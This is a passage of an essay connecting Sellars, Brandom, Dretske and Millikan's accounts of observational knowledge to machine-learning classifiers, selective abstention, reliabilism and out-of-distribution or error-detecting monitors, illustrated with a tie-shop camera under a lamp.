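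In *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, an extract from the same essay, Sellars (1956) asks when a report such as "This is green" expresses knowledge. He starts from what the philosopher H. H. Price called the thermometer view. On this view, it is enough that the speaker tends to say "This is green" if and only if he is looking at a green object in standard conditions.

Sellars keeps this as the first requirement. The report must have authority, meaning that other people can infer from it that something green is there. The second requirement, which Sellars calls the decisive one, is that the reporter must recognise this authority. John has to know that when he says "This is green" in standard conditions, there is generally a green object in front of him. For that he needs the concepts of green, of saying "This is green" and of standard conditions.

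A thermometer can meet only the first requirement, because people can infer the temperature from its reading but it has no knowledge of its own accuracy. A selective classifier with a proven error limit of 1% is in the same position. The proof gives the shop owner an excellent reason to rely on the labels, but the classifier itself does not have that reason.

### The threatened regress

The second requirement seems to make a first observation impossible. To know by looking that this tie is green, John must already know that his colour reports are reliable. He presumably learned that from earlier observations, but to make those he would also have needed to know that his reports were reliable, and so on without end.

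Sellars replies that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it. John must *now* know that his reports are reliable and be able to cite past cases as evidence, but he need not have known at the time what they were cases of. As a small child he said "green" out of trained habit, without expressing knowledge. As an adult he can remember that he said it in front of green things, and he can use that as evidence. In a 1963 note, Sellars added that a person can directly know a past fact that he could not have put into concepts at the time.

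This removes the logical circle, but it relies heavily on memory, and few adults can recall a single occasion from when they learned colour words. John could probably cite more recent cases, such as the evenings when his neighbours nodded.

Concepts develop in a similar way. Sellars holds that nobody has the concept of green without having many other concepts, though people acquire the underlying habits piece by piece. According to McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars’s essay called “Empiricism and the philosophy of mind”?*, Sellars's target is traditional empiricism, the view that experience gives people knowledge that presupposes no other empirical knowledge. Sellars accepts that other beliefs rest on observation reports, but adds that the reports also rest on general knowledge, and that inquiry is rational because it can put "any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once".

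The reply to the regress also applies to classifiers. Training a network on labelled examples resembles John's childhood, when he acquired responses without knowing what they were good for. If that history doesn't prevent John from having knowledge later, then having been trained can't by itself rule out knowledge in a machine. Whether the machine has knowledge depends on what it can do once it has been trained.

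### Brandom's parrot

Brandom distinguishes two abilities in an observer like John. The first is a reliable disposition to respond differently to different stimuli. Iron has such a disposition, because it rusts in some surroundings and not in others. So does a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot might make this noise exactly when a person would say the words.

The second ability is taking part in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. A person who says "That's red" endorses a claim that follows from "That's scarlet", implies "That's coloured" and is incompatible with "That's green". The parrot does not connect these claims, so its squawk means nothing to it, although people can draw conclusions from the squawk as they do from a measuring instrument. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) applies the distinction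 to machines and groups purely reactive systems with the parrot as "simple performers".

The softmax makes the tie camera's labels exclude each other whatever they mean, so its probability for "green" falls whenever its probability for "blue" rises. This may make the camera seem slightly better than the parrot, but the same would happen with "blue" and "silk" if the owner added "silk" as a third label, even though plenty of ties are both.

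### Abstention as one more response

Suppose the parrot's owner also trains it to keep quiet whenever the lamp is on. The parrot now makes no more mistakes under the lamp than John does, but it has only acquired another response to a stimulus. Followers of Sellars can say the same of a selective classifier, which gives no label when a number computed from the image falls below a threshold. John also gives no verdict on the tie's colour, but he has a reason that he can state, test and revise.

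Stating the reason separates cases that a threshold treats alike. Suppose the camera's confidence is 0.7 for both a teal tie in daylight and a blue tie under the lamp. With a threshold of 0.8, it abstains on both. John would say that the first tie is between blue and green in any light, and that the second looks green because of the lamp.

John can test his reason by taking the tie outside. Abstention gives neither the camera nor its owner any information about which check would settle the question. The system that photographs a scene with up to 27 combinations of camera settings comes closer to what John does, because it gathers more evidence. But it runs the same procedure whatever the problem is, and it would not switch to a different lamp.

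He can also revise it. If the building's owner installs bulbs that imitate daylight, John can check a few ties by the window and go back to calling them green or blue. A selection head that had learned to reject yellowish images would keep rejecting them until somebody retrained it, even if the yellow now came from something harmless, such as new wallpaper behind the counter.

This argument is convincing against a fixed threshold. It is weaker against learned systems in general, because Brandom describes even the grasp of reasons as a practical ability, knowing how to tell what follows from what. An opponent can therefore reply that John's reasons are also dispositions, just far more numerous and better connected. Brandom's description of these abilities does not rule out that training could produce them.

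*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes a more hopeful comparison between language models and Brandom's inferentialism, which explains a sentence's meaning by its role in inference. Brandom's version includes perceptual experience in that role, while a more extreme version leaves it out. The paper suggests that models trained only on text may fit the extreme version, while those that also take in images could fit Brandom's. Such a model might combine a response to the tie with inferences about the light, though a system that states its conditions in words may still state the wrong ones.

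### Labels and descriptions

Richter (2020), in *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary*, applies the distinction to labelling in machine learning. An algorithm is good at its task if it classifies objects reliably, but Richter, following Sellars and Brandom, holds that reliable classification is not yet description. Describing a thing means placing it in what Sellars calls "a space of implications".

Brandom illustrates the difference with a person who finds boxes with red, green and yellow labels and can sort them perfectly by colour. The labels describe the boxes only once this person learns that the owner puts red on boxes to throw away, green on boxes to keep and yellow on boxes that need another look. In Richter's own example, someone classifies a blackberry by recognising that it is red and unripe, and uses that classification as a premise when concluding that nobody should eat it yet.

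Richter also argues that examples can't completely define a concept, and illustrates this with a case from a programming textbook by John Guttag. Someone shown a cobra and a rattlesnake might conclude that reptiles are cold-blooded, scaly, poisonous, legless and egg-laying. A boa constrictor shows that poison and eggs aren't essential. The remaining features fit a salmon but not an alligator. Dropping "legless" admits the alligator but doesn't exclude the salmon. Only someone who already knows which animals are reptiles can see that the rule is wrong.

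This second argument has little force against modern classifiers, which can separate salmon from snakes without a short list of defining features. The point about consequences is harder to answer. The owner could give the label "green" a consequence by connecting the camera to a machine that puts green ties on one shelf and blue ties on another. But the owner would have chosen that consequence, and the classifier would produce the same label if the machine put green ties in the bin.

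### Machine outputs as testimony

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from Brandom. They argue that to assert something is to perform an act for which the speaker is responsible, and that machines can't be responsible for what they do. On their view, machines therefore can't assert anything, and their outputs aren't testimony. They compare the outputs to the parrot's squawk and conclude that the outputs "lack conceptual content altogether".

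They allow that a parrot's squawk can still be useful, since a listener can infer that something red is nearby if the squawk reliably goes with red things. But the listener is then reasoning from the fact that the parrot squawked. When a person says that the tie is red, the listener can use the claim itself as a premise and hold the speaker to it. A machine's output gives people a reason for belief only if a person vouches for it, and that person remains responsible if the output is wrong.

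Someone who vouches for a machine usually needs a way to tell whether it is working properly. Sparrow and Flenady allow that it may be enough for a person with a record of sound judgment to have watched it work reliably over time, even without a full explanation of its internal workings. On this view, the owner of the tie shop is the one who knows the standard conditions. If she has checked the camera only by day, she can vouch for its daytime labels but not for those it gives under the lamp.

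The premise about responsibility is the most disputable part of the argument. Sparrow and Flenady argue that responsibility requires the possibility of remorse and punishment, which people can make sense of only in beings with expressive faces and bodies. They admit this is controversial and say that any other reason for denying machines moral responsibility would support their argument equally well.

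They also discuss ChatGPT, which could already state, at least sometimes, that red things are coloured and can't be green at the same time. They reply that ChatGPT can't stop when a traffic light turns red, or be responsible for failing to stop. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the reply depends on responsibility alone.

Responsibility, however, is different from knowing one's standard conditions. A machine might identify the lamp as the cause of an error, predict which other ties the lamp would affect and ask for a photograph taken outdoors. By Sparrow and Flenady's argument, it would still have asserted nothing. The premise that asserting is an act comes more from Brandom than from Sellars, who says explicitly that the correctness of a report need not be the correctness of an action. Sellars's second requirement concerns what the reporter knows and leaves open whether anyone could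 blame or punish it.

### Classifiers that look for a justification

Some engineers have tried to build justification into the classifier. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, start from the classical definition of knowledge as justified true belief and treat the classifier's label as its belief. A system in use can't check whether its label is true, so they drop truth from the definition and ask only whether the training examples justify the belief.

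For an input x, the system picks out a few layers of the network. In each chosen layer i, it finds the training examples whose activations lie within a set distance of those of x. The labels of these neighbours form the support S_i(x). If any chosen layer has no neighbours, the justification J(x) is empty. Otherwise J(x) contains every label that occurs in any of the supports. The system then compares J(x) with the network's own label:

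- "I know", if J(x) contains that label and no other.
- "I may know", if J(x) contains that label and at least one other.
- "I don't know", if J(x) is empty or doesn't contain that label.

Suppose the camera labels a tie blue. If the tie's neighbours in two chosen layers are all blue, the answer is "I know". If one layer also has a green neighbour, the answer is "I may know". If either layer has no neighbours, the answer is "I don't know". These answers depend heavily on the maximum distance at which an example counts as a neighbour. If it is very small, no input has neighbours and the answer is always "I don't know". If it is very large, every input has neighbours from every class and the answer is always "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose the distance that gives the most "I know" answers on held-out data.

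They compared this with a threshold on the largest softmax probability. Some of the tests used adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network err.

| Test images | Softmax threshold: share accepted | Accuracy on those | Neighbour rule: share "I know" | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary | 62.2% | 99.8% | 59.0% | 99.7% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0.0% | – |
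| Traffic signs, ordinary | 46.6% | 100% | 48.8% | 99.9% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | 63.1% | 6.4% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The two methods perform about equally well on ordinary images. On adversarial ones the neighbour rule is far more cautious, but it still answered "I know" for 14% of the altered traffic signs, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. On power-grid stability data with moderate random noise added, 26% of its "I know" answers were wrong.

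The rule improves on some of the detectors described earlier. In case (b), the lamp may move a blue tie's features to the centre of the green cluster, where a detector that uses only those features does not flag it. If Virani and colleagues' system also uses features from an early layer, where the yellow cast is still present, it may find no neighbours there and answer "I don't know". It may give the same answer in case (a), where the label is right. The distinction between "I may know" and "I don't know" also separates a teal tie, whose neighbours have different labels, from one that resembles nothing in the training set.

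In case (c) the system would wrongly output "I know", because the blue tie's neighbours would be green in every layer. John was in the same position when Jim came in, since everything he had seen that looked like that tie had been green. But John could then treat his mistake as evidence about the lighting and become more careful with every other tie under the lamp. The system cannot detect its mistake, and if somebody corrected the label and added the image to the training set, the only effect would be that it output "I may know" for images close to that one.

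The neighbours' labels support the prediction only if similar images show things of the same colour, and the system doesn't represent or check this assumption. Virani and colleagues call a version of this problem their most crucial difficulty. Mathematical distance between inputs may not match difference in meaning, especially in the early layers. A yellow cast changes every pixel, so a photograph of a tie under the lamp may be further from a daylight photograph of the same tie than from one of a different tie. In Sellars's terms, the system can cite particular cases but lacks the general knowledge that makes them evidence.

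### A more rudimentary concept of green

John's first evenings in the shop raise a difficulty for Sellars. Sellars says that John had learned to use colour words correctly, but also that having the concept of green requires knowing which conditions are right for judging colour. Someone who has only seen colours in those conditions would seem to have had no occasion to learn this.

When Sellars republished the essay in 1963, he added a note that eases the difficulty. He accepted that a person could in principle learn a rudimentary concept of green without learning to talk about how things look. Someone with a richer concept can challenge "It is green" with "It merely looks green". On this reading, John began with the rudimentary concept and acquired the richer one after the lamp arrived. Sellars insisted that even the rudimentary concept presupposes a set of other concepts.

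The concession therefore doesn't help a camera with two labels, which lacks the related concepts. It may help a system that can connect "green" with "coloured", "not red" and many other concepts but doesn't know how lamplight affects the apparent colour of ties. Such a system might have a concept of green without being able to represent its standard conditions. Its reports would still not express knowledge, because the note concerns what it takes to have a concept and doesn't change the second requirement for knowledge. Brandom relaxes that requirement too, so that the person who knows the reports are reliable needn't be the reporter.

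## The view that the conditions need only hold

The fifth view drops Sellars's second requirement. A reporter's standard conditions have to hold, but neither the reporter nor anyone else has to know that they do. On this view, John already knew the colours of his ties by day, before he had thought about light. The lamp removed the conditions on which that knowledge depended, but didn't expose a gap in it.

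The best-known version is reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. Vandenburgh (2023) explains in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that, under reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process with a high probability of producing true beliefs. For someone who believes whatever a classifier outputs, that probability is the classifier's accuracy in the relevant situations. Reliabilism is a form of externalism. According to McDowell (2018) in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, externalists hold that a reliable way of forming beliefs can be enough for knowledge, even if the believer has no idea that it is reliable.

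Fred Dretske supports the view with ordinary cases. A person looking at a wine bottle in good light can see that it is half full without an argument about eyesight or lighting. He also wanted to allow that frogs and dogs can know things, even though they can't justify anything.

### Dretske's definition of information

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, states the view in terms of probability. Let r be a signal, s the thing it is about, F a property, and k what the receiver already knows. The signal carries the information that s is F if and only if

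P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if there is certain to be some given the reading, and this would not be certain without it. The second condition means that a signal can't inform people of what they already know.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring certainty. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal that gave "the tie is blue" and "the tie is silk" a probability of 0.91 each could carry both pieces of information but not the information that the tie is blue silk, which might have a probability of only 0.83. Information would also be lost when signals are copied in a chain, because the probability could fall below 0.9 after two copies even if each step stayed above it. And any threshold below certainty would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't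 know that it is red.

The connection also has to be lawful. A thermometer carries no information about another room that happens to be equally warm, because it would give the same reading if that room cooled down.

Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information. If a friend has agreed to signal their arrival with three quick knocks, a pause and three more, a listener who recognises the pattern knows that the friend has arrived, but one who would have believed it after any knock doesn't, even if the friend is at the door. Similarly, a camera that labels ties "green" because the green ones have a square price tag gives the right label without responding to the colour.

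### Channel conditions

A probability of 1 seems impossible to achieve. Dretske discusses an instrument whose pointer moves along a scale. Engineers would normally say that its reading carries information about the quantity it measures. But the spring could weaken, the electrical resistance of the leads could change, or a prankster could interfere. If the probability calculation includes all these possibilities, no reading makes the value of that quantity certain.

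Dretske replies that anyone doing the calculation always takes some things as fixed and considers how others vary against that background. He calls this background the channel conditions, and assigns departures from it a probability of zero. He compares this to how people use the word "empty". If dust and air molecules counted as things, no refrigerator would be empty. Dretske admits that the choice of which conditions count as stable enough is somewhat pragmatic, even arbitrary.

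This explains why a signal normally carries no information about its own channel. Suppose the pointer moves by the current divided by the spring's stiffness. A reading of 6 means 6 amps if the stiffness is 1, but it could mean 6 amps or 3 if the stiffness might have fallen to 0.5. If the spring's soundness is a channel condition, it already has a probability of 1, so the reading can't add information about it. If the soundness is in doubt, the reading doesn't make either it or the current certain. A plausible reading can't establish that the instrument works, although an impossible one can reveal a fault.

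The photograph in case (b) contains a yellow cast as well as a tie. The cast can carry information about the lamp, but only if, for instance, the shop's wall is still white and the camera's sensors respond to colour as before. These are channel conditions of the signal about the lamp, and the cast carries no information about them, so case (b) is not a counterexample, though it may look like one.

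Checking the conditions an output depends on therefore requires a second signal over another channel. A technician can test the spring with a known current, but the test depends on the source that supplies the current. Another test could check the source, but it would have conditions of its own. Checking has to stop at conditions that hold without being checked. The same is true of John, who relies on daylight and his own eyes when he takes a tie outside.

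Dretske denies that knowing something requires knowing that one knows it. Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, quotes his remark that no signal can rule out that a freak accident or a deceptive demon produced it. This is a good argument against requiring a reporter to represent *all* of its conditions. It doesn't show that a reporter may ignore any particular condition, and Sellars asked only for general knowledge of which conditions are standard.

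Jäger objects that Dretske's definition allows signals to carry information about their own reliability after all. If a label makes it certain that a tie is green, it also makes it certain that the tie is not a blue one that looks green to the camera because of the light. If that was less than certain beforehand, the label meets both clauses of the definition and so carries that information. Jäger concludes that Dretske must either accept such results, even for the sceptic's demon, or give up the definition.

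The definition leaves room for a reply. Suppose there was a 1% chance beforehand of a blue tie lit so as to produce exactly this image. The image would occur in that case too, so some chance of a blue tie remains afterwards, and the label never made it certain that the tie was green. If the chance was zero beforehand, the label adds no information about that possibility. The reply requires Dretske to assign zero probability to the sceptic's possibilities whenever he calculates information. It also means that, in the shop, the lamp's being off is no longer a channel condition once the lamp is a real possibility.

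### Millikan's Normal conditions

The philosopher Ruth Millikan reaches a similar position from biology. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) says, roughly, that an item has the function of doing something if it is a copy of earlier items that did it, and exists partly because they did. An item can also derive its function from the device that produced it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped it and so helped their owners survive and reproduce. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function.

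Normal conditions, with a capital N, are those that explain how a mechanism performed its function during the history in which it was selected. They need not be common. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan points out that a bigger fish eats the average little fish, but this is not how little fish survived as a species. Mechanisms that act on the outside world fail especially often, because the conditions they need aren't always present.

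A mechanism does not have to represent these conditions either. Millikan's example in *A Bet With Peacocke* is the dance a honeybee uses to direct other bees to nectar. The dance varies with the location of the nectar, and the other bees use it to fly there. They will succeed only if the weather is moderate, the air is clean enough, the sun is not in eclipse and no trap lies on the route. The dance represents the location but none of these conditions, because bees do not vary the dance to match them and have no way of using such variations.

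This gives a test for when a detector has the function of representing its conditions. Something must produce a state that varies systematically with the condition, and something else must use that state successfully because it matches the condition. These past successes must also explain why the arrangement exists. Millikan applies her definition to learned behaviour and artefacts as well as organs, so training can plausibly serve the same role as natural selection.

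A camera trained only in daylight fails the test because none of its states has the function of tracking the light, even though daylight explains why its labels were right in training. A selection head trained on lamp-lit photographs comes closer, since its output falls when an image is yellowish. But this drop was useful in training because low outputs matched wrong labels, so on Millikan's account the output represents at most that the label is likely to be wrong, not that the scene is lit by a lamp.

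Suppose instead that one part of a network estimates the colour of the light and a later part subtracts that colour before choosing a label. The subtraction helps if the estimate matches the light, but does harm if the yellow comes from new wallpaper. If training kept the two parts because matching estimates led to correct labels, the estimate's function is to represent the light, and the wallpaper makes it misrepresent the light. The network can represent the light without a general understanding of lamps. The estimate has its own Normal conditions, such as a white wall, which the network may not represent.

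Millikan disagrees with Dretske about how strict information must be. *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* (2001) argues that most of what animals need to know about their surroundings is not available as information in Dretske's original sense. A less strict notion would let a creature represent one kind of thing even if the creature can't tell that kind from another. The camera could then represent green ties despite case (c). Dretske also allows for mistakes, by identifying the content of a belief with the kind of information that the underlying state developed to carry during learning.

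### Barn façades

Philosophers often use an example that Goldman published in 1976 against simple reliabilism. A driver with good eyesight happens to look at a real barn and believes that it is a barn. But the countryside is full of façades that she would also have taken for barns. Many philosophers deny that she *knows* it is a barn, although her belief is true and comes from a generally reliable process.

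In *Transferring Knowledge*, Graham (2000) explains the case with Dretske's theory, on which the information a signal carries depends on local circumstances. Quail tracks in the snow ordinarily carry the information that a quail has passed. If students have been making fake quail tracks nearby, the tracks carry only the information that there are quail *or* pranksters about. Likewise, the driver's experience carries only the information that there is a barn or a façade. For her to know that there is a barn, the area must be free of façades, but she doesn't have to know that it is.

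Graham extends the point to reports. In his example, the army of a small country has bribed or threatened the country's reporters into writing that the president has been assassinated, whether or not it happens. Only Andy refuses. He then witnesses the president's assassination and reports it. Jenny reads his article, but she would have believed any other newspaper too. Andy's article carries the information that the president is dead, but Jenny's belief doesn't rest on a state that carries it, because a false report would have put her in the same state.

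The shop could have this problem if it installed one camera by the window and three under lamps, all sending labels to a stock list that didn't record which camera produced each one. The camera by the window would be as reliable as before, but an assistant who read "green" on the list wouldn't know that the tie was green.

On this view, a reporter can lose knowledge without any change in itself or in the thing it reports on, and it may be unable to detect the loss. Externalists accept this, since the same is true of a fuel gauge. But the view does not solve the practical problem for an engineer who wants the camera to raise an alarm when the lamp goes on.

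### Reliable over what range?

Reliability is a proportion, so it depends on which cases one counts. If a classifier is always right in daylight and always wrong under a lamp, and 90% of its photographs were taken in daylight, it is 90% reliable over all its photographs but 100% reliable over the daylight ones. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which process to assess the generality problem. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, adds that choosing the process still leaves open which range of cases to measure it over.

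Buijsman argues that almost every neural network is unreliable when judged over all possible inputs. In one experiment he cites, a network that recognised vehicles perfectly in typical positions misclassified 97% of their possible poses, and classified a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute. It would be excessive to conclude that nobody can have a justified belief based on such a network.

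Splitting the process more finely causes the opposite problem. If every factor that affects accuracy defines a separate process, each process ends up containing only right answers or only wrong ones, and every true belief is justified. Someone who multiplies numbers by adding them would count as reliable for 2 × 2.

Graham later suggested measuring a process's reliability in the circumstances in which it acquired its function, which is close to Millikan's idea. Buijsman doubts that this works for AI. The training data may leave out ordinary circumstances, such as stop signs with a few strips of tape on them, which networks have misread. The designers' intentions are no better a guide, because designers can expect too much or too little of a system. What people ordinarily regard as normal is not an adequate standard either. Software that inferred gender from faces was about 99% accurate for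 white men but only about 65% accurate for the group on which it did worst, and all of these faces were normal.

His own proposal counts cases where the input is similar to the actual one and either the output or the correct answer has similar content. The reliability must also not be accidental, as it is for Fortuna, a character invented by the philosophers David Henderson and Terry Horgan. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, so she now takes every yellow building for a barn, and she happens to be in an area where all the real barns, and no other buildings, are yellow.

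The proposal helps with faces but not with case (c), where any range defined by similarity between images includes both ties or neither. Vandenburgh makes a related point about x-rays. Moving a patient by a few centimetres can change the pixels a lot but hardly changes the situation. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's x-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the two patients' images would be identical but their situations very different. Whoever chooses the range therefore has to know which circumstances matter.

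### Brandom's scorekeeper and McDowell's answer

As McDowell explains it, Brandom thinks that Sellars's requirement that observers know their own reports are reliable would turn seeing into inferring. John would have to reason that he is inclined to say "green", that he is usually right in such light, and that the tie is therefore green. Brandom instead assigns this inference to a scorekeeper, someone who credits John's report and keeps track of what he is entitled to claim. John can then know the colour even if he doesn't consider himself reliable, provided that he understands what he is claiming.

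McDowell replies that Brandom recognises only one kind of support, the kind a premise gives to a conclusion, and that Sellars describes a second. While looking at the tie, John can say "This is a good light for telling the colours of things by looking." This statement helps show that he is entitled to call the tie green, although he doesn't infer the colour from it. His observation presupposes his knowledge of the light. Sellars can therefore require John to know the standard conditions and still hold that he *sees* the colour.

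This is a convincing defence of Sellars against the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that all knowledge has to meet his requirement. McDowell himself accepts that animals without language know things in a related sense. An animal that flees from a predator is responding to a good reason to flee, but it can't step back and ask whether the reason is good. Dretske's frog, and perhaps a classifier, could know things in this related sense and still differ from John.

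### Computational reliabilism and safety

Juan Durán adapts reliabilism to machine learning in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*. He argues that people can be justified in believing a network's outputs without understanding its internal workings, but that they need indicators of reliability from outside the algorithm. One group of indicators concerns technical matters, such as how engineers collect data and maintain the system. A second concerns how the system implements scientific theories and is used in research, and a third concerns whether scientific and public communities accept it through debate. No single indicator guarantees reliability, and the importance of each depends on what the system is used for.

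Durán argues that high accuracy alone does not justify believing a classifier's output. He discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. It achieved an AUROC of 0.95. When it was retrained with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not mere overfitting. Durán nevertheless holds that the network's output does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because its high score on those photographs does not show that facial traits are a sound basis for that conclusion.

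Durán's theory is less purely externalist than Goldman's. For Goldman, a reliable process justifies a belief whether or not anyone has noticed that the process is reliable. Durán wants people to identify the indicators, a role that resembles that of Brandom's scorekeeper. The network still doesn't have to represent anything about its own reliability.

Vandenburgh argues that users should demand more than reliability. If 2% of patients have a disease, a network that always outputs "healthy" is right 98% of the time, but its output does not depend on the patient's health and, by Dretske's definition, carries no information. Vandenburgh therefore considers a classifier trustworthy only if its users are in a position to *know* that its outputs are correct. He proposes that such knowledge requires the outputs to be safe, meaning that they are also true in similar situations where the classifier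 would give the same output.

One example is a network for diagnosing Covid-19 from chest x-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, which tended to differ in the amount of space above the shoulders, and the network used that difference. It might be right about most patients and still be unsafe, because a healthy patient whose x-ray had the same spacing as the Covid images could be misdiagnosed. Researchers tested this by combining healthy lungs with backgrounds from images of Covid patients, and the network did worse on the altered images.

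Safety also depends on where people use the system. Suppose another network detects Covid reliably but also labels SARS as Covid. In a hospital with 99 Covid patients and one SARS patient, 1% of its Covid diagnoses are wrong. In a hospital with 60 Covid patients and 40 SARS patients, 40% are wrong. On Vandenburgh's account, even the correct diagnoses in the second hospital don't give doctors knowledge, because each of those patients could easily have had SARS, as in the case of the countryside full of façades.

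Vandenburgh does not require a network to withstand every possible attack. People can know they are looking at a zebra even though someone could have painted a mule to look like one, as long as nobody nearby is likely to. An engineer can therefore make a classifier's outputs safer by keeping attackers away from it, without changing the classifier.

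## Do the warning signals follow error or unfamiliarity?

Even if a classifier can be reliable without representing the conditions it depends on, someone has to detect when those conditions stop holding. Engineers use confidence scores and out-of-distribution detectors for this. Warnings from these tools often increase with the error rate, because classifiers tend to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. To find out whether the warnings follow error or unfamiliarity, researchers look for unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels correctly and mislabeled inputs that trigger no warning.

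| | The label is right | The label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A tie looks yellowish under the lamp but still comes out "blue" | A scarf comes out "blue", and the detector flags it |
| No alarm | A plain blue tie in daylight comes out "blue" | A blue tie under the lamp comes out "green" with high confidence |

The flagged scarf and the plain tie in daylight fit either explanation, but the other two cells distinguish between the explanations. Most benchmarks for unfamiliarity don't capture this difference, because they record whether a detector separates two collections of images but not whether the classifier labelled each image correctly.

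### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it rejects. They define the scope of a classifier f as

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct label for x. An ideal monitor accepts the inputs in this set and rejects all others, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. The scope depends on the particular network, so it can change when engineers retrain the network on the same data. Existing detectors can still be used, but engineers measure them against a different target.

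Error is also a better-defined target than unfamiliarity. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Those figures don't establish the step at which the photographs leave the training distribution. It is usually clear whether the network labelled a given photograph correctly, although the researchers ask whether one very bright picture of a dog should still count as a dog.

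Their main experiment simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by using each image's known origin. They mixed ordinary test images with images of new classes, blurred or brightened images, or adversarial images, in 54 combinations of data and network. They then calculated the detector's *recall*, the share of the classifier's errors that it flagged, and its *precision*, the share of flagged images that the classifier got wrong.

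Suppose the tie camera mislabels ten of 100 familiar ties and all of 100 scarves. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs flags every scarf and none of the ties. It catches 100 of the 110 errors, for a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 1. Now replace the scarves with 100 ties under the lamp, of which the camera mislabels 20. The detector flags all 100 of these ties, but 80 of them are correctly labeled, and it catches only 20 of the 30 errors, for a recall of 0.67.

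The experiment showed the same pattern. Median recall was below 0.93 with new classes and lower still with altered and adversarial images, where precision also dropped considerably. These figures depend on both the detector and the mix of inputs. If the shop had received only ten scarves, the perfect detector would have caught ten of 20 errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the results depended on whether the target was errors or unfamiliar images. A method called Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input if its features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features, had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar images. When they left misclassified training images out when drawing the boxes, average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small, but it illustrates the difference between the two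 targets, since a training image is fully familiar but can still be misclassified.

### Overlapping features

Li and colleagues explain why a classifier's features can fail to reveal an unfamiliar object. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because the training task did not require the network to learn what separates the two. The Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the known classes, detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Since the network has no label for dogs, it misclassified every dog that the score failed to flag.

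To see how far this problem extends to larger networks, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to the features of both familiar and foreign images. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from examples of the foreign images, which a real detector doesn't have. Even the oracle couldn't clearly separate the two kinds on difficult collections. Li and colleagues treat its shortfall from an AUROC of 1 as an error that no feature-based method can remove. That claim is somewhat too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. A curved boundary might separate more of the images, and earlier layers may contain information that the last features have lost.

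Ordinary detectors also do worse than the oracle because they give weight to irrelevant features. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. A familiar input then has a squared distance of about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. If a foreign input differs by four standard deviations in one feature and is ordinary in the rest, its squared distance averages 116, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. A detector that used only the relevant feature would rate the input as extremely unusual.

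Li and colleagues measured how much this harms detection. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of features varies most, to familiar and foreign images together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best for each foreign collection. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For two of the four networks, both transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

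However, the useful directions did not transfer to other foreign collections. With one transformer, the 32 directions computed from ImageNet and a foreign collection called ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that collection but made detection of textures and nature photographs significantly worse. An engineer who doesn't know what foreign inputs will look like therefore can't choose the directions in advance.

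Confidence-based scores have a different weakness because they measure doubt about which known label applies. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes networks unsure how to label them. Confidence scores separated these familiar photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores detect unfamiliarity poorly here, but low confidence may still be a good guide to error. If a photograph shows both a desk and a lamp and the benchmark accepts only "desk", a network undecided between them has a considerable chance of being marked wrong.

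The opposite mistake was also common. Across 14 networks, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of foreign ones. Another test used a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its confidence scores accepted over 95% of the sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three categories, so the model may have been right about many of those pairs. The result shows that the scores failed to detect the change of source, but not that they failed to detect errors.

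### Ensembles, outliers and scale

Li and colleagues argue that the usual improvements do not remove this mismatch. They object to Bayesian methods because plausible networks disagree less as training data accumulate, while foreign objects remain just as common. The same objection applies to ensembles when they are used to detect unfamiliar objects, but not when they are used to rank familiar inputs by their chance of error, the task at which they did best in Rabanser and Papernot's comparison.

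Combining distance with confidence doesn't reliably help either. Adding the two scores improved the detection of textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on nature photographs or ImageNet-OOD. Both scores depend on the same features, so both fail if a dog's features match a cat's.

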